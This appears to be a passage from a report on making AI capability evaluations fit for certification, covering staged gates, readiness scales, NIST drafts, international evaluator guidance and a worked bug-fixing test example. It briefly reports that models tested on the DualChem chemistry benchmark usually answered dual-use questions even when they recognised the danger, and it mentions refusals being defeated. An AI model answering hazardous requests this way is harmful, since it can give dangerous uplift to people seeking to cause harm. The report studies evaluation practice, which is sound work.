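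The guidelines also include a template for stating results, which names the population, the AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. Under this template, the laboratory result would read "Among novices over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone." This wording is hard to misread as "AI does not help with biology".

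Nobody has yet shown that studies which follow the framework are better, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. It advises expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses the framework for policy. A standards body could adopt individual requirements, most of which have long been used in medicine and psychology, without the whole list.

### Results that arrive after the model has gone

The strongest practical objection to field studies is that they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. The newest model in METR's comparison was already about six months old when the comparison appeared. If every field study describes systems that nobody buys any more, a certifier might as well rely on the benchmark.

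A field study can validate the test as well as the model. Once a team has established how scores relate to accepted fixes, it can test a new system in a few days and use that relationship to predict the outcome. This works only if equal scores still mean equal capability for the new system, which is the invariance discussed earlier, and if its score falls within the range the study covered. Acceptance must also keep the same meaning. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined within months, which could change what an accepted fix indicates.

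The team can check the line with a small test by giving a new system 60 recent bugs to fix. Suppose the line predicts that developers will accept 60% of the fixes, with a range from 38% to 82%, but they accept only 12 of the 60 (20%). Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as high as about 32%, which is still below the range. The team should then stop using the line for that kind of system and collect new outcomes.

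Few existing studies could support such a line. METR has test scores and acceptance rates for the same models, but only for five of them, and it is unclear whether the relation between the two is stable. Across all five, acceptance rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Without GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. If the gap is widening, a line fitted to older models would overestimate acceptance rates for newer ones. Kirgis and colleagues avoid this problem because they can repeat their evaluation with each new model and fresh unpublished papers, provided they find authors willing to spend days grading the results.

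## Using staged gates to decide when an evaluation is ready

The bug-fixing team now has a lot of evidence, but its quality is uneven. The definition is careful and the tasks have been audited, but the predictions of how a system will perform at a firm are rough. Somebody has to decide what purposes, if any, this evidence is good enough for. Stage gates are one way to organise that decision. They are decision points that an evaluation passes only when specified evidence exists. A team can finish all its planned work and still fail a gate, because passing depends on the results.

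### Readiness levels and medical qualification

The best-known staged scale is NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles of a technology, to 9, where a system has been proven in operation. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) adapt the scale to AI and describe a European version that groups the levels by their source of evidence. Levels 1 to 4 rest on laboratory results, 5 and 6 on realistic or simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 on real operation.

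A level describes how far a technology has come, but it doesn't stop anyone from moving on too early. Alexander Lavin and colleagues therefore added gates when they adapted the levels for machine learning. As Vasquez and colleagues describe it, this version has ten levels, and a project leaves one only when reviewers from several disciplines agree that it has met the criteria. Lavin and colleagues also allow "switchbacks", in which a project returns to an earlier level because later work has exposed a problem. A certification test would need switchbacks too, since contamination or saturation can undermine evidence that was sound a year earlier.

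Medicine offers a closer precedent, because its regulators judge measuring tools separately from the products tested with them. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this qualification, and applies it to tools such as biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a response to treatment) and patient questionnaires. The tool's developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence, and the agency must accept each before the developer can move to the next. It qualifies a tool only for a stated context of use. In 2016, it qualified total kidney volume as a way to select patients for trials in polycystic kidney disease, because patients with larger kidneys tend to get worse sooner. The qualification did not extend to using kidney volume as proof that a drug works. Once a tool is qualified, any drug company may use it in its stated context without justifying it again,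 but the agency can withdraw the qualification.

Endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera, offers a looser example of staged gates. According to the limbic's *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy*, an expert panel wants new indicators validated against outcomes such as missed lesions. It urges professional bodies to relate each new measure to established ones, agree on acceptable stand-ins for patient outcomes, set thresholds for reporting, and keep evaluating the measure after adoption. No agency enforces these recommendations, but they follow the order that an AI test should, establishing the link to outcomes before anyone relies on the score.

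### A ready system and a ready test

Readiness levels usually describe a system, and a system can be far more mature than the test used to judge it. Hundreds of firms might have used a bug-fixing product for two years while the bug reports in its only test still contained the answers. A test can also be more mature than the system, as when a thoroughly validated test shows that a new product fixes almost nothing.

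Most published scales for AI rate systems rather than evaluations of them. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) places a single released version of an AI agent on one of eight levels, according to how well its developers have shown that it is reliable, safe and observable. The paper also describes a prototype from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that grades agent products by their benchmark results, which assumes the benchmarks are good. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide a matrix for outside assessors to rate how an organisation designed, built and deployed a system. They tried it on two systems and interviewed six experts about it, and they describe the evidence as early. A high rating on any of these scales would be very weak evidence that the bug-fixing test measures bug-fixing.

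One partial exception is *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), which grades evaluation results for neural prediction models. The top tier is for preregistered results that passed an audit, followed by unaudited results from several random starting points (seeds), then results from a single seed. The researchers have also logged 147 changes so far and stopped four defective launches. But the tiers mostly reflect how carefully somebody produced a result, so a preregistered and audited result on a badly defined capability could still reach the top tier.

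In *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes three stages of maturity for the whole field. A nascent field has few agreed practices, and its researchers mostly explore. A maturing field has informal norms, which are not yet firm enough for comprehensive laws. A mature field has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and people know in advance what follows from a given result. The paper compares these stages with the history of aviation, where pioneers first tried to get planes to fly at all, basic standards emerged between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical safety rules followed after about 1960.

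Apollo Research placed AI evaluation in the first stage, and cited a study in which small changes to prompt format moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. In its account, evaluators in a mature field could state how much of a system's possible input a test covers, and could guarantee, for example, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use. To support that guarantee with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no bad outcomes, far more than the 200 tasks in the bug-fixing test.

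The field still has not reached that point. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still work without uniform rules. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the sources of variation increase as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a system, and then to testing several agents working together. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still lists how to test whole systems as an open question.

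### A composite set of gates

AI capability evaluations appear to have no accepted gate scheme. The table below combines material from the sources cited in this section and earlier ones. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether evaluations that pass it are better. The sections from "Stating the claim and defining the capability" to "Comparing test scores with performance outside the test" describe the methods for the first five gates.

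| Gate | Question | Evidence | Who should decide | What sends the test back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | What is the capability, and how will people use the score? | A definition with exclusions, the test conditions, and a validity argument | Experts in the work, with the people who will use the score | Experts read the definition differently, or the title claims more than the definition |
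| 2. Task evidence | Do the tasks require the capability and little else? | A blueprint, independent ratings, a pilot, and audits of passes as well as failures | Practitioners who did not write the tasks | Faulty checks, missing kinds of task, shortcuts or leaked answers |
| 3. Repeatability | How far would the score move with other tasks, runs or graders? | Repeat runs, intervals that allow for related tasks, and graders' error rates | A statistician from outside the team | A margin too wide for the intended decision |
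| 4. Stability | Does the score stand for one capability, and does it keep its meaning across systems, set-ups and dates? | Results by kind of task, runs in several harnesses, and links between versions | A measurement specialist with confidential access to the tasks | A change that should not matter reverses the conclusion, or an average hides a gap |
| 5. Outcome evidence | Do scores predict results outside the test? | A comparison, planned in advance, with an outcome that users care about | Users of the score, with a researcher who has no stake in the test | Predictions too rough for the use, or wrong for some users |
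| 6. Independent replication | Can outsiders get the same result from the written method? | A full rerun, with an explanation of any difference | The outside team | Outsiders cannot run the test, or they reach another conclusion |
| 7. Limited trial use | What happens when people act on the score? | Records of decisions, errors, costs and attempts to game the test | The certifier, with the trial's users | People stretch the score beyond its terms, or errors cost more than the score saves |
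| 8. Certification use | Does current evidence support this certificate? | Up-to-date evidence for every earlier gate, a justified pass mark, and a plan for withdrawal | A certifying body that gains nothing from a pass | A new kind of system, contamination, saturation or a failed outcome check |

The order of the gates follows Kane's chain of inferences. If the hidden checks are wrong, a field study of how scores relate to outcomes is largely wasted. The gates set the order of decisions, but a team can work on several at once. A team that waits until the fifth gate to recruit firms will lose a year unnecessarily.

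Few AI evaluations would pass the sixth gate today. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences surely come from legitimate differences in set-up, but readers often can't tell which, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them.

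*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to replicate their work where feasible. When the tasks are private, replication is feasible only if the outside team gets confidential access to them. It also matters who pays that team. NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic between outside evaluators and AI companies, with possible conflicts of interest. A developer seeking a certificate for its product should not choose who decides whether the test is ready.

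### Rules for weighing the evidence

Gates need rules for what counts as evidence, and the two 2026 scales for AI systems include several that would also work for tests. Vasquez and colleagues combine three earlier frameworks into a nine-level scale called the AI Readiness Level. Under their rules, only completed work counts, so the bug-fixing team would get no credit for planning to try a second harness. When the evidence fits two neighbouring levels, the lower one applies. A claim of broad capability needs equally broad evidence.

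They also do not allow a project to inherit readiness from a component that somebody else has already proved. For tests, this would mean that a new version, or a successor built in the same way, does not inherit its predecessor's readiness. Under this rule, OpenAI would not have recommended SWE-bench Pro before auditing its tasks.

Naik and colleagues propose rating the quality of something separately from the strength of the evidence for it. They rate each of 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and record whether the evidence is documentation, code, actual runs or independent testing. The first two levels need only documentation and code, but higher levels require the safety behaviours to appear in runs. The Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, set a precedent by grading the rigour of the evaluation separately from the security functions that the vendor claims.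 Applied to the bug-fixing test, this rule would distinguish a team that says its graders are accurate from one that has let outsiders check a sample.

The two scales treat missing evidence differently. Vasquez and colleagues lower a rating only when a text admits to a gap, which makes sense for classifying short descriptions of research projects, since these leave a lot out. Naik and colleagues report a level as undetermined if nobody could check its requirements. A certifier should be stricter than either and count missing evidence as a failed gate, because the people proposing a test have to show that it is valid. Otherwise a team could get a better result by not looking for faults.

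### Averages and weakest links

Once reviewers have rated the evidence, somebody has to combine the ratings. Suppose a test gets 4 out of 4 for its definition, its tasks and its repeatability, but 1 for outcome evidence. The two obvious rules give very different answers:

average = (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 3.25

weakest link = min(4, 4, 4, 1) = 1

Nobody knows whether the scores predict anything outside the test, even though the average, at 81% of the maximum, looks like a pass. A fourth excellent report on the tasks would still leave that unknown.

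Both rules have precedents in software, as Naik and colleagues recount. The OpenSSF Scorecard, which checks the security of open-source projects, takes an average weighted by risk. The ML Test Score, which rates whether a machine learning system is ready for use, takes the minimum over four sections so that a team can't neglect one of them. The readiness scale of Vasquez and colleagues also uses a minimum:

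level = min(*ℓ*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *ρ*)

Here *ℓ* is the level that the most realistic demonstration supports. Each *c* is a cap of 9, 6 or 4 for one of six matters, such as the quality or legality of the data, and 9 means no cap. *ρ* is 7 for work in a regulated field that mentions no certification, and 9 otherwise. In one case, an AI reviewer proposed level 7 for a student's image-analysis project because anybody could access it online, but a cap lowered the level to 4. The researchers thought the 7 was too generous, so taking the minimum also kept the reviewer's mistake from affecting the result.

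The weakest-link rule suits certification better than averaging, because a strong step in a validity argument cannot make up for a weak one. Averaging is reasonable when a strength can make up for a weakness elsewhere. For example, more tasks can make up for fewer runs of each, because adding either reduces the same margin of error. An average also uses all the information, which helps when the aim is to rank or predict. Naik and colleagues mention a study in which a weighted composite of five qualities correlated at 0.83 with 15 specialists' ratings of how ready AI agents were for deployment, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone.

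Under the weakest-link rule, a single mistaken rating can fail a good test. Suppose reviewers wrongly fail a sound gate 5% of the time and their errors are independent. A test that deserves to pass all eight gates would then fail at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). Requiring two reviewers to fail a gate independently would cut this to 2%, but it would also let more faults through. If each reviewer misses a given fault 20% of the time, the pair would let it pass 36% of the time. It would probably be better to have the reviewers state the exact evidence behind a failure and let the team answer it. The certifier should also publish all the ratings, because a "1" alone doesn't show how much work remains.

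### How far the scales have been validated

Neither 2026 scale has been validated as thoroughly as a certifier would want the tests themselves to be. Vasquez and colleagues tried theirs on ten graduate theses from one institution, using one AI model. No human experts had rated the theses, so the study could not measure accuracy. A single model applying an earlier AI version of the NASA scale gave an average level of 6.2 and rated six of the ten student projects as prototypes in real operation. A panel of separate AI reviewers applying the new scale gave an average of 4.5. The lower figure is more believable for student projects, but nobody has shown it is right.

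The more useful finding is that separate reviewers may catch more problems than a single one. A single AI reviewer who judged everything at once saw no problem with a project on detecting tomatoes. On the panel, the reviewer responsible only for data quality quoted a passage describing the validation images as unbalanced, and this lowered the level from 5 to 4. This happened in only two of the ten theses, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the composite table, where different people decide different gates. The panel's chairperson, also an AI model, could lower a result but never raise it. A certifying body could adopt the same limit, so that a director under commercial pressure could refuse a test but not waive a gate.

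Naik and colleagues applied AgentStripes to 30 public agent projects, using only their code and documentation. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 remained undetermined because the AI judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, though agreement was easier to reach because 29 of the projects had initially received one of just two results. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Someone should therefore set the list of documents that every reviewer will see before a gate review.

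In that study, the results depended on the thresholds for the levels, not on the weights in the scoring formula. This matters to anyone designing gates, because committees can spend months arguing about weights that don't change the results. The researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they say they have not yet calibrated the settings or validated the levels. The composite table has even less support, because it borrows ideas from these scales and only argument backs its usefulness.

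### What evaluators agree on

Agreement among evaluators would at least show which requirements a gate scheme could adopt without much dispute. In 2026 a group called Evals-Consensus looked for such agreement using the Delphi method, which RAND (2023) describes as a structured way to gather expert opinion anonymously over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for well-known experts to sway the group. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a researchers' newsletter, reports that the organisers fixed their protocol in advance and sought people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. By June, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), they had published guidance on how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, with a public statement of support.

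Individuals and organisations around the world signed the statement, which suggests support from several sectors. But signatures aren't evidence that the practices work, and people could volunteer for the consultation, so it may have attracted those who already cared about good practice. The guidance would make a reasonable starting point for a practice standard, though a certifier would still have to judge whether a particular test is good enough.

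Certification also depends on whether outsiders can verify what evaluators decided before a run. The bug-fixing team's 170 passes clear the 80% mark under some interval formulas but not others. The team says it chose its formula before seeing the result, but an outsider can verify this only if somebody recorded the choice beforehand. Evaluators may have good reasons to resist this check, such as delay or the risk of exposing private tasks. Leaving a dated, sealed copy of the plan with a third party would address most of these concerns. The check can be optional for research, but a certifier has little to rely on without it.

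### Delay and early commitment

One objection is that eight gates take too long. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* summarises an analysis of 60 language-model benchmarks, which found that half were already saturated. Older benchmarks and smaller ones were the most affected, and keeping the tasks private gave no clear protection. A test that takes three years to certify could be too easy by the time it is certified. Meanwhile, buyers would choose systems based on advertising, which is worse evidence than an imperfect test.

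Gates can also make early choices permanent. Once the bug-fixing team has passed the first gate with a definition that leaves out tidiness, it has a strong reason not to add tidiness later, because it would have to repeat much of the work. By then, developers will have built their systems to suit the definition and may also resist a change.

The reply to the first objection is to allow provisional use at a lower gate. A test with sound tasks can help researchers find weaknesses in their models, even if its margin of error is wide. A test that also ranks systems dependably can help a firm decide which ones to try. Uses at lower gates need less evidence because mistakes there do less harm and are easier to reverse. Experts from the EU's AI Office and elsewhere apply a similar principle in a *Science* policy forum described in the same newsletter. They would first ask whether an evaluation is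 suitable and necessary, then weigh its burden against its effectiveness.

People tend to stop treating provisional labels as provisional. They reported SWE-bench Verified scores as a measure of coding ability long before anyone had audited the tasks thoroughly. A provisional approval therefore needs an end date and a short list of permitted decisions, and it should lapse if the team doesn't apply for the next gate. Switchbacks only partly answer the second objection. They let a team reopen a definition, but the team still has to repeat work, so a certifier should expect pressure to leave poor early choices alone. The best protection is to keep the first version narrow and easy to replace.

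### The bug-fixing test at the gates

The hypothetical team follows the medical practice of qualifying a tool for one context at a time, and asks for its evaluation to be qualified for two uses. The first is to help firms choose which systems to try on their own bugs, with a developer reviewing every fix. The second, more ambitious use is to certify that a system can fix at least 80% of the bugs covered by the definition, which buyers would take as a guide to results in their own firms.

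| Gate | What the team has | For choosing systems to try | For a certificate at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | A written definition, exclusions, conditions and validity argument | Pass | Pass for now |
| 2. Task evidence | 200 sound tasks left from 220, with too few multi-file faults | Pass | Pass, with the planned weights restored |
| 3. Repeatability | An interval of 78.2% to 91.8%, and 3 wrong passes in a recheck of 60 | Pass | Fail |
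| 4. Stability | Success on 90% of simpler faults and 73% of complicated ones | Pass, if the team reports both rates | Fail |
| 5. Outcome evidence | A correlation of 0.8 over 12 systems, and a predicted 38% to 82% of fixes accepted | Pass | Fail |
| 6. Independent replication | No run by an outside team | Not yet | Fail |
| 7 and 8. Trial and certification use | Nothing | Not needed | Not reached |

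The weights are a small problem, because if simpler faults counted for 70% of the score and complicated ones for 30%, as the blueprint intended, the system's result would fall only from 85% to 84.6%.

Repeatability is harder to fix. Allowing for related bugs within each repository, the system would have to solve at least 174 of the 200 tasks for its whole interval to be above 80%. It solved 170, and the recheck suggests that about eight of those were not real fixes. The team can easily find out how many were wrong by having developers check the other 110 passes. If the score stayed at 85%, doubling the test to 400 tasks from 40 repositories would narrow the interval to between 80.2% and 89.8%. That would be just enough to meet the 80% threshold, but only if wrong passes are rarer than the recheck suggests.

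At the fourth gate, the team finds that the claim is too broad. Systems' scores on simpler and complicated faults have a correlation of only 0.4, so systems that do well on simpler faults do not reliably do well on complicated ones. A single certificate for "fixing reported bugs" would cover both and could badly mislead a buyer with many multi-file faults. The team therefore returns to the first gate to choose between certifying only simpler faults and certifying the two kinds separately. Separate certification would need around 300 complicated tasks instead of 55.

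The weakest-link rule gives a more useful verdict than an average across the gates, which would make the test look respectable because most of the work on definition and tasks is good. Under this rule, the team may publish the test for a year as a provisional aid to choosing systems, but it should not issue certificates. Every score should appear with both success rates and the margin of error, and the team should advise firms to try each system on their own bugs first. The team's next step is to decide which kinds of fault the certificate will cover. It should do this before paying for more tasks, a larger field study or an outside team, because the choice determines what all three must measure.

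## What standards bodies and AI institutes require now

Government institutes published a good deal on AI evaluation in 2026, mostly practice standards in the form of drafts and voluntary guidance on how to plan, run and report a test. The bug-fixing team therefore probably can't rely on an official requirement to settle what its gates leave open. Official tests have also begun to appear, but they are too new to have much evidence behind them.

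### NIST's drafts

NIST's January draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), covers benchmarks that a computer can run and score. It has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies and outside evaluators, and following it is voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March. An international guide finished in July built on the draft and still linked to its first version, so a buyer who sees "follows AI 800-2" in a contract should ask which version the seller means.

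NIST asked commenters which practices in the draft were established and which were still emerging. Until it has an answer, a certifier would struggle to justify failing a test merely for departing from the draft. NIST also lists validity first among its open measurement questions. It notes that claims about a capability such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the benchmark measured, and asks how evaluators can ensure that their instruments are valid. NIST can hardly enforce a threshold for validity while it still treats validity as a research question.

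The August draft, AI 200-2, is about designing an assessment for one organisation's needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents it as suitable for everything from statistical models to agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance officers, describes the four stages: an organisation sets out its objectives, decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and then interprets and questions the results.

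Suppose a firm wants to clear its open bugs without giving its reviewers more work. Using the framework, it might measure accepted fixes and review time, try a system on last month's bugs, and then ask whether a month was long enough to tell. That would be good evidence for the firm's own decision. But another firm might care more about security faults and build a different assessment, and nobody could compare the two results. The framework is therefore useful for the extrapolation and decision steps of the validity argument, but a poor basis for a certificate that many buyers will read.

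Corporate Compliance Insights says organisations should ask whether an evaluation told them what they needed to know about the system in its intended use, rather than treat "passed TEVV" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) as the goal. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, including on how to define those four terms, which a certificate could not rely on until people agreed what they meant.

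### From a draft to a formal standard

NIST guidance does not become an international standard by itself, but the agency is trying out a way to speed up standardisation. According to NIST slides, it picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, collects comments, and passes the result to a standards body as a "zero draft", which gives the body an advanced text to start from. The first two topics are AI testing and how to document models and datasets.

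NIST released the outline for the testing document in 2025 and described it as an overarching framework that should fit with the international standards on AI testing published by ISO and IEC. Under the outline, practitioners would start from an objective, derive requirements from it, and choose methods that can show whether a system meets them. The outline also allows for characteristics that are testable in theory but infeasible to test in practice. This is sound advice on choosing a method, but a team could follow all of it without learning whether the 200 bugs in its evaluation represent the bugs that firms have.

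ISO and IEC documents differ in authority. A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. A technical specification sets requirements, but the two bodies use it when a subject is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on a full standard. An international standard needs the widest agreement. A vendor who advertises a test as "based on ISO guidance" could be referring to any of the three.

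Two full standards would matter to a bug-fixing certificate, although neither was written for AI. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory has to validate its own methods but only verify standard ones, so the team's test might get a closer review before it is adopted as a standard than at any time afterwards. ISO/IEC 17065 requires bodies that certify products, processes and services to be impartial and to leave the final decision to someone who did not carry out the evaluation. The certifier checks products against requirements that someone has already chosen.

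### What the international network asks of evaluators

*Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed guidance that several governments have agreed on. The network's members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union. They wrote it for outside evaluators who run tests that somebody else has built.

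Such evaluators should first decide why they are testing, then define the construct precisely and state what the definition leaves out. They should then check whether the evaluation measures that construct. The network asks them to justify the benchmark's relevance to real applications, explain how the tasks and scoring fit the definition, compare the benchmark with similar ones, and discuss its limitations. Before adopting a public benchmark, evaluators should inspect its tasks by hand where possible and judge how accurately its authors describe what it measures.

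This advice is good and close to the first two gates, but an evaluator can satisfy nearly all of it through documentation alone. Someone who used the spoiled bug-fixing test could list as a limitation that the bug reports quote the corrected code, and still report 85%. To turn the advice into a gate, a certifier would have to add that some limitations disqualify a test.

The network also does not cover how to build an evaluation, which is where most content evidence comes from, or how to interpret the results, which matters because the educational testing standards define validity as a property of the interpretation. It leaves out evaluations of AI agents too, although many of the practices apply to them, so the team would have to look elsewhere for advice on designing its harness. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International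 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network is more specific about automated grading. It wants evaluators to compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators to measure what a machine can score instead of what they meant to measure. The bug-fixing team, for example, left tidiness out of its definition at least partly because hidden checks cannot judge it.

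The network also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on different tasks from those used for the final score, so that they don't fit the harness to the tasks that count. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported result. For the bug-fixing test, that would leave at most 60 of the 200 tasks for the reported result. A score of 85% on 60 tasks has a margin of about nine points either way, compared with five on all 200, even before allowing for related bugs. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in the tuning set is usually what matters. The team would do better to write extra tasks for tuning and keep all 200 for the score.

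Comparability can conflict with realism, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. The network's answer is to grade every system's output in the same way, but to match prompts and settings only as closely as the test's purpose requires. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do, for example, learn little from a prompt that suits it badly.

The document does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first, and the network describes this as an open question. According to UK AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute has since proposed that evaluators work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, begin with light testing, and go deeper if they find a signal. The missing order of priority is a problem for certification because two evaluators could each skip half of the practices and both claim to have followed the guidance as far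 as their budgets allowed.

### Official tests on unseen data

NIST is also starting to run tests itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 27 July that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) would grade models using what it calls a sequestered testbed, with data that the agency keeps to itself. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, testing was to begin in the summer and expand in four phases, starting with a small number of outside models and tasks. Participation is voluntary, and anyone may submit a model that works with the programme's interface and meets its criteria.

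Testing models on data that developers have never seen prevents the simplest form of contamination, and an agency that sells no models has little reason to favour one. But private tasks can still be wrong, as some in FrontierMath were, and outsiders cannot find errors in tasks they are not allowed to read. NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the programme begins with few datasets and tasks. If the programme later adds many more, it will need to link scores from different phases, much as the bug-fixing team planned to do for its replacement tasks.

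In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that it built with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST describes CAISSI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Many of the questions describe a process that could produce something useful or dangerous. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, sampling error alone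 is about four percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish an average model from the best ones.

A DualChem score supports a claim about how accurately a model answers questions like those in the benchmark. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get from a model, but DualChem tests the model without any novices. Forecasters made a similar leap from model ability to novice performance before the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, and greatly overestimated how many novices with models would finish the core tasks. A claim about uplift would need a study of people, or at least evidence that DualChem scores predict the results of such studies.

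Besides accuracy, DualChem examines how models respond to risk. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible dual use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These findings concern safeguards, and a certifier should keep them separate from findings about capability. Suppose a model could answer 70% of the questions correctly but refused a fifth of them at random. It would score 56% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 70% if they were left out. The second figure is more relevant to a claim about danger because it is closer to what somebody might get by defeating the refusals.

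FedScoop reports that Scale kept the data private so that models could not have seen it, and that the company hopes the project will be a blueprint for other fields. Scale's policy chief said it could "easily go build this over and over again". The process may well transfer to other subjects, but each new evaluation needs its own evidence of validity, as the broken tasks in Scale's SWE-bench Pro showed.

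### Laws that require an evaluation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it does not name the protocols. Until a European standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, so the code's criteria for a good evaluation are important.

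The network notes that an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity concerns whether flaws in the test could explain the result, and external validity concerns whether the result holds outside the test. The list does not name construct validity, though a strict reading could cover most of it. The spoiled bug-fixing test should fail on external validity, for the same reason it failed at the extrapolation step.

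A lenient reader might accept the spoiled test as externally valid. When the network's members listed their points of agreement in February, they explained external validity mainly through realistic conditions, such as a harness that resembles real applications and a realistic balance between cost and performance, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The spoiled test could have both. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree that the code requires external validity but disagree about whether a particular evaluation has it, and this wording would not settle the disagreement.

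The rules on access are also vague. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. They report that evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information, which can weaken their conclusions. An evaluator with three days and a basic interface might miss a capability that three weeks of elicitation would have revealed, and the developer could still say it had complied. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a related complaint from Carly Tryens that such rules demand security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

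In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. These voluntary promises may give evaluators far more to examine, but evaluators still have no uniform rules for judging what they find.

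Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes up the same problem, asking how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised outsiders access. In the bug-fixing example, an evaluator with the model's weights, its training records and interviews with the whole staff would still get 85% from the spoiled test. Access helps only if the evaluator uses it to check something specific, such as whether the known fixes were in the training data or whether the developer tried ten harnesses and reported the best result. A certifier should ask which checks the evaluator made and what result would have changed the verdict.

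### The case for waiting

The best-known official statement against certifying now is in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify systems. People still quote this statement, although models and tests have changed a great deal since. The page is undated, but the institute wrote it before changing its name in February 2025.

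UK AISI's reasons have held up despite their age. Its staff thought they were still far from being able to claim that they could draw out the most a determined user could get from a model. They also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a weak result in one area was little guide to performance in another. And they advised against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, since those tests do not mirror real use. More recent evidence supports these concerns. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, and Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

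UK AISI's objection was to certificates that give confident assurance that a system is safe. Such a certificate has to cover everything dangerous the system might do, including with tools nobody has built yet. A certificate for bug-fixing only has to show that a system can fix bugs under stated conditions, and a developer will review every fix. The objection is therefore much weaker against a bug-fixing certificate, though it is strong against a safety one. The institute's stated aim also included setting capability thresholds and defining in advance which results would count as crossing them, which is most of what a pass mark requires.

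UK AISI also thought independent evaluations were worth doing before the science matured, because they check companies' claims and help developers find weaknesses. It planned to start with automated tests lasting a few days, follow any worrying result with one or two weeks of manual work, and then, if necessary, spend several weeks working with experts and human participants. It left open whether a quick test could wrongly clear a model that a longer one would have caught. That uncertainty is a good reason to withhold a certificate that a model is safe.

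### The case for common practice first

NIST and the international network have so far worked mostly on common ways of working. The argument for doing this before certification is that evaluators cannot tell whether a test is good while they report it in incompatible ways. Nearly all the published results that Reuel and colleagues collected lacked a setting needed to reproduce them. Until reporting improves, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between two laboratories comes from the model, the harness or a mistake.

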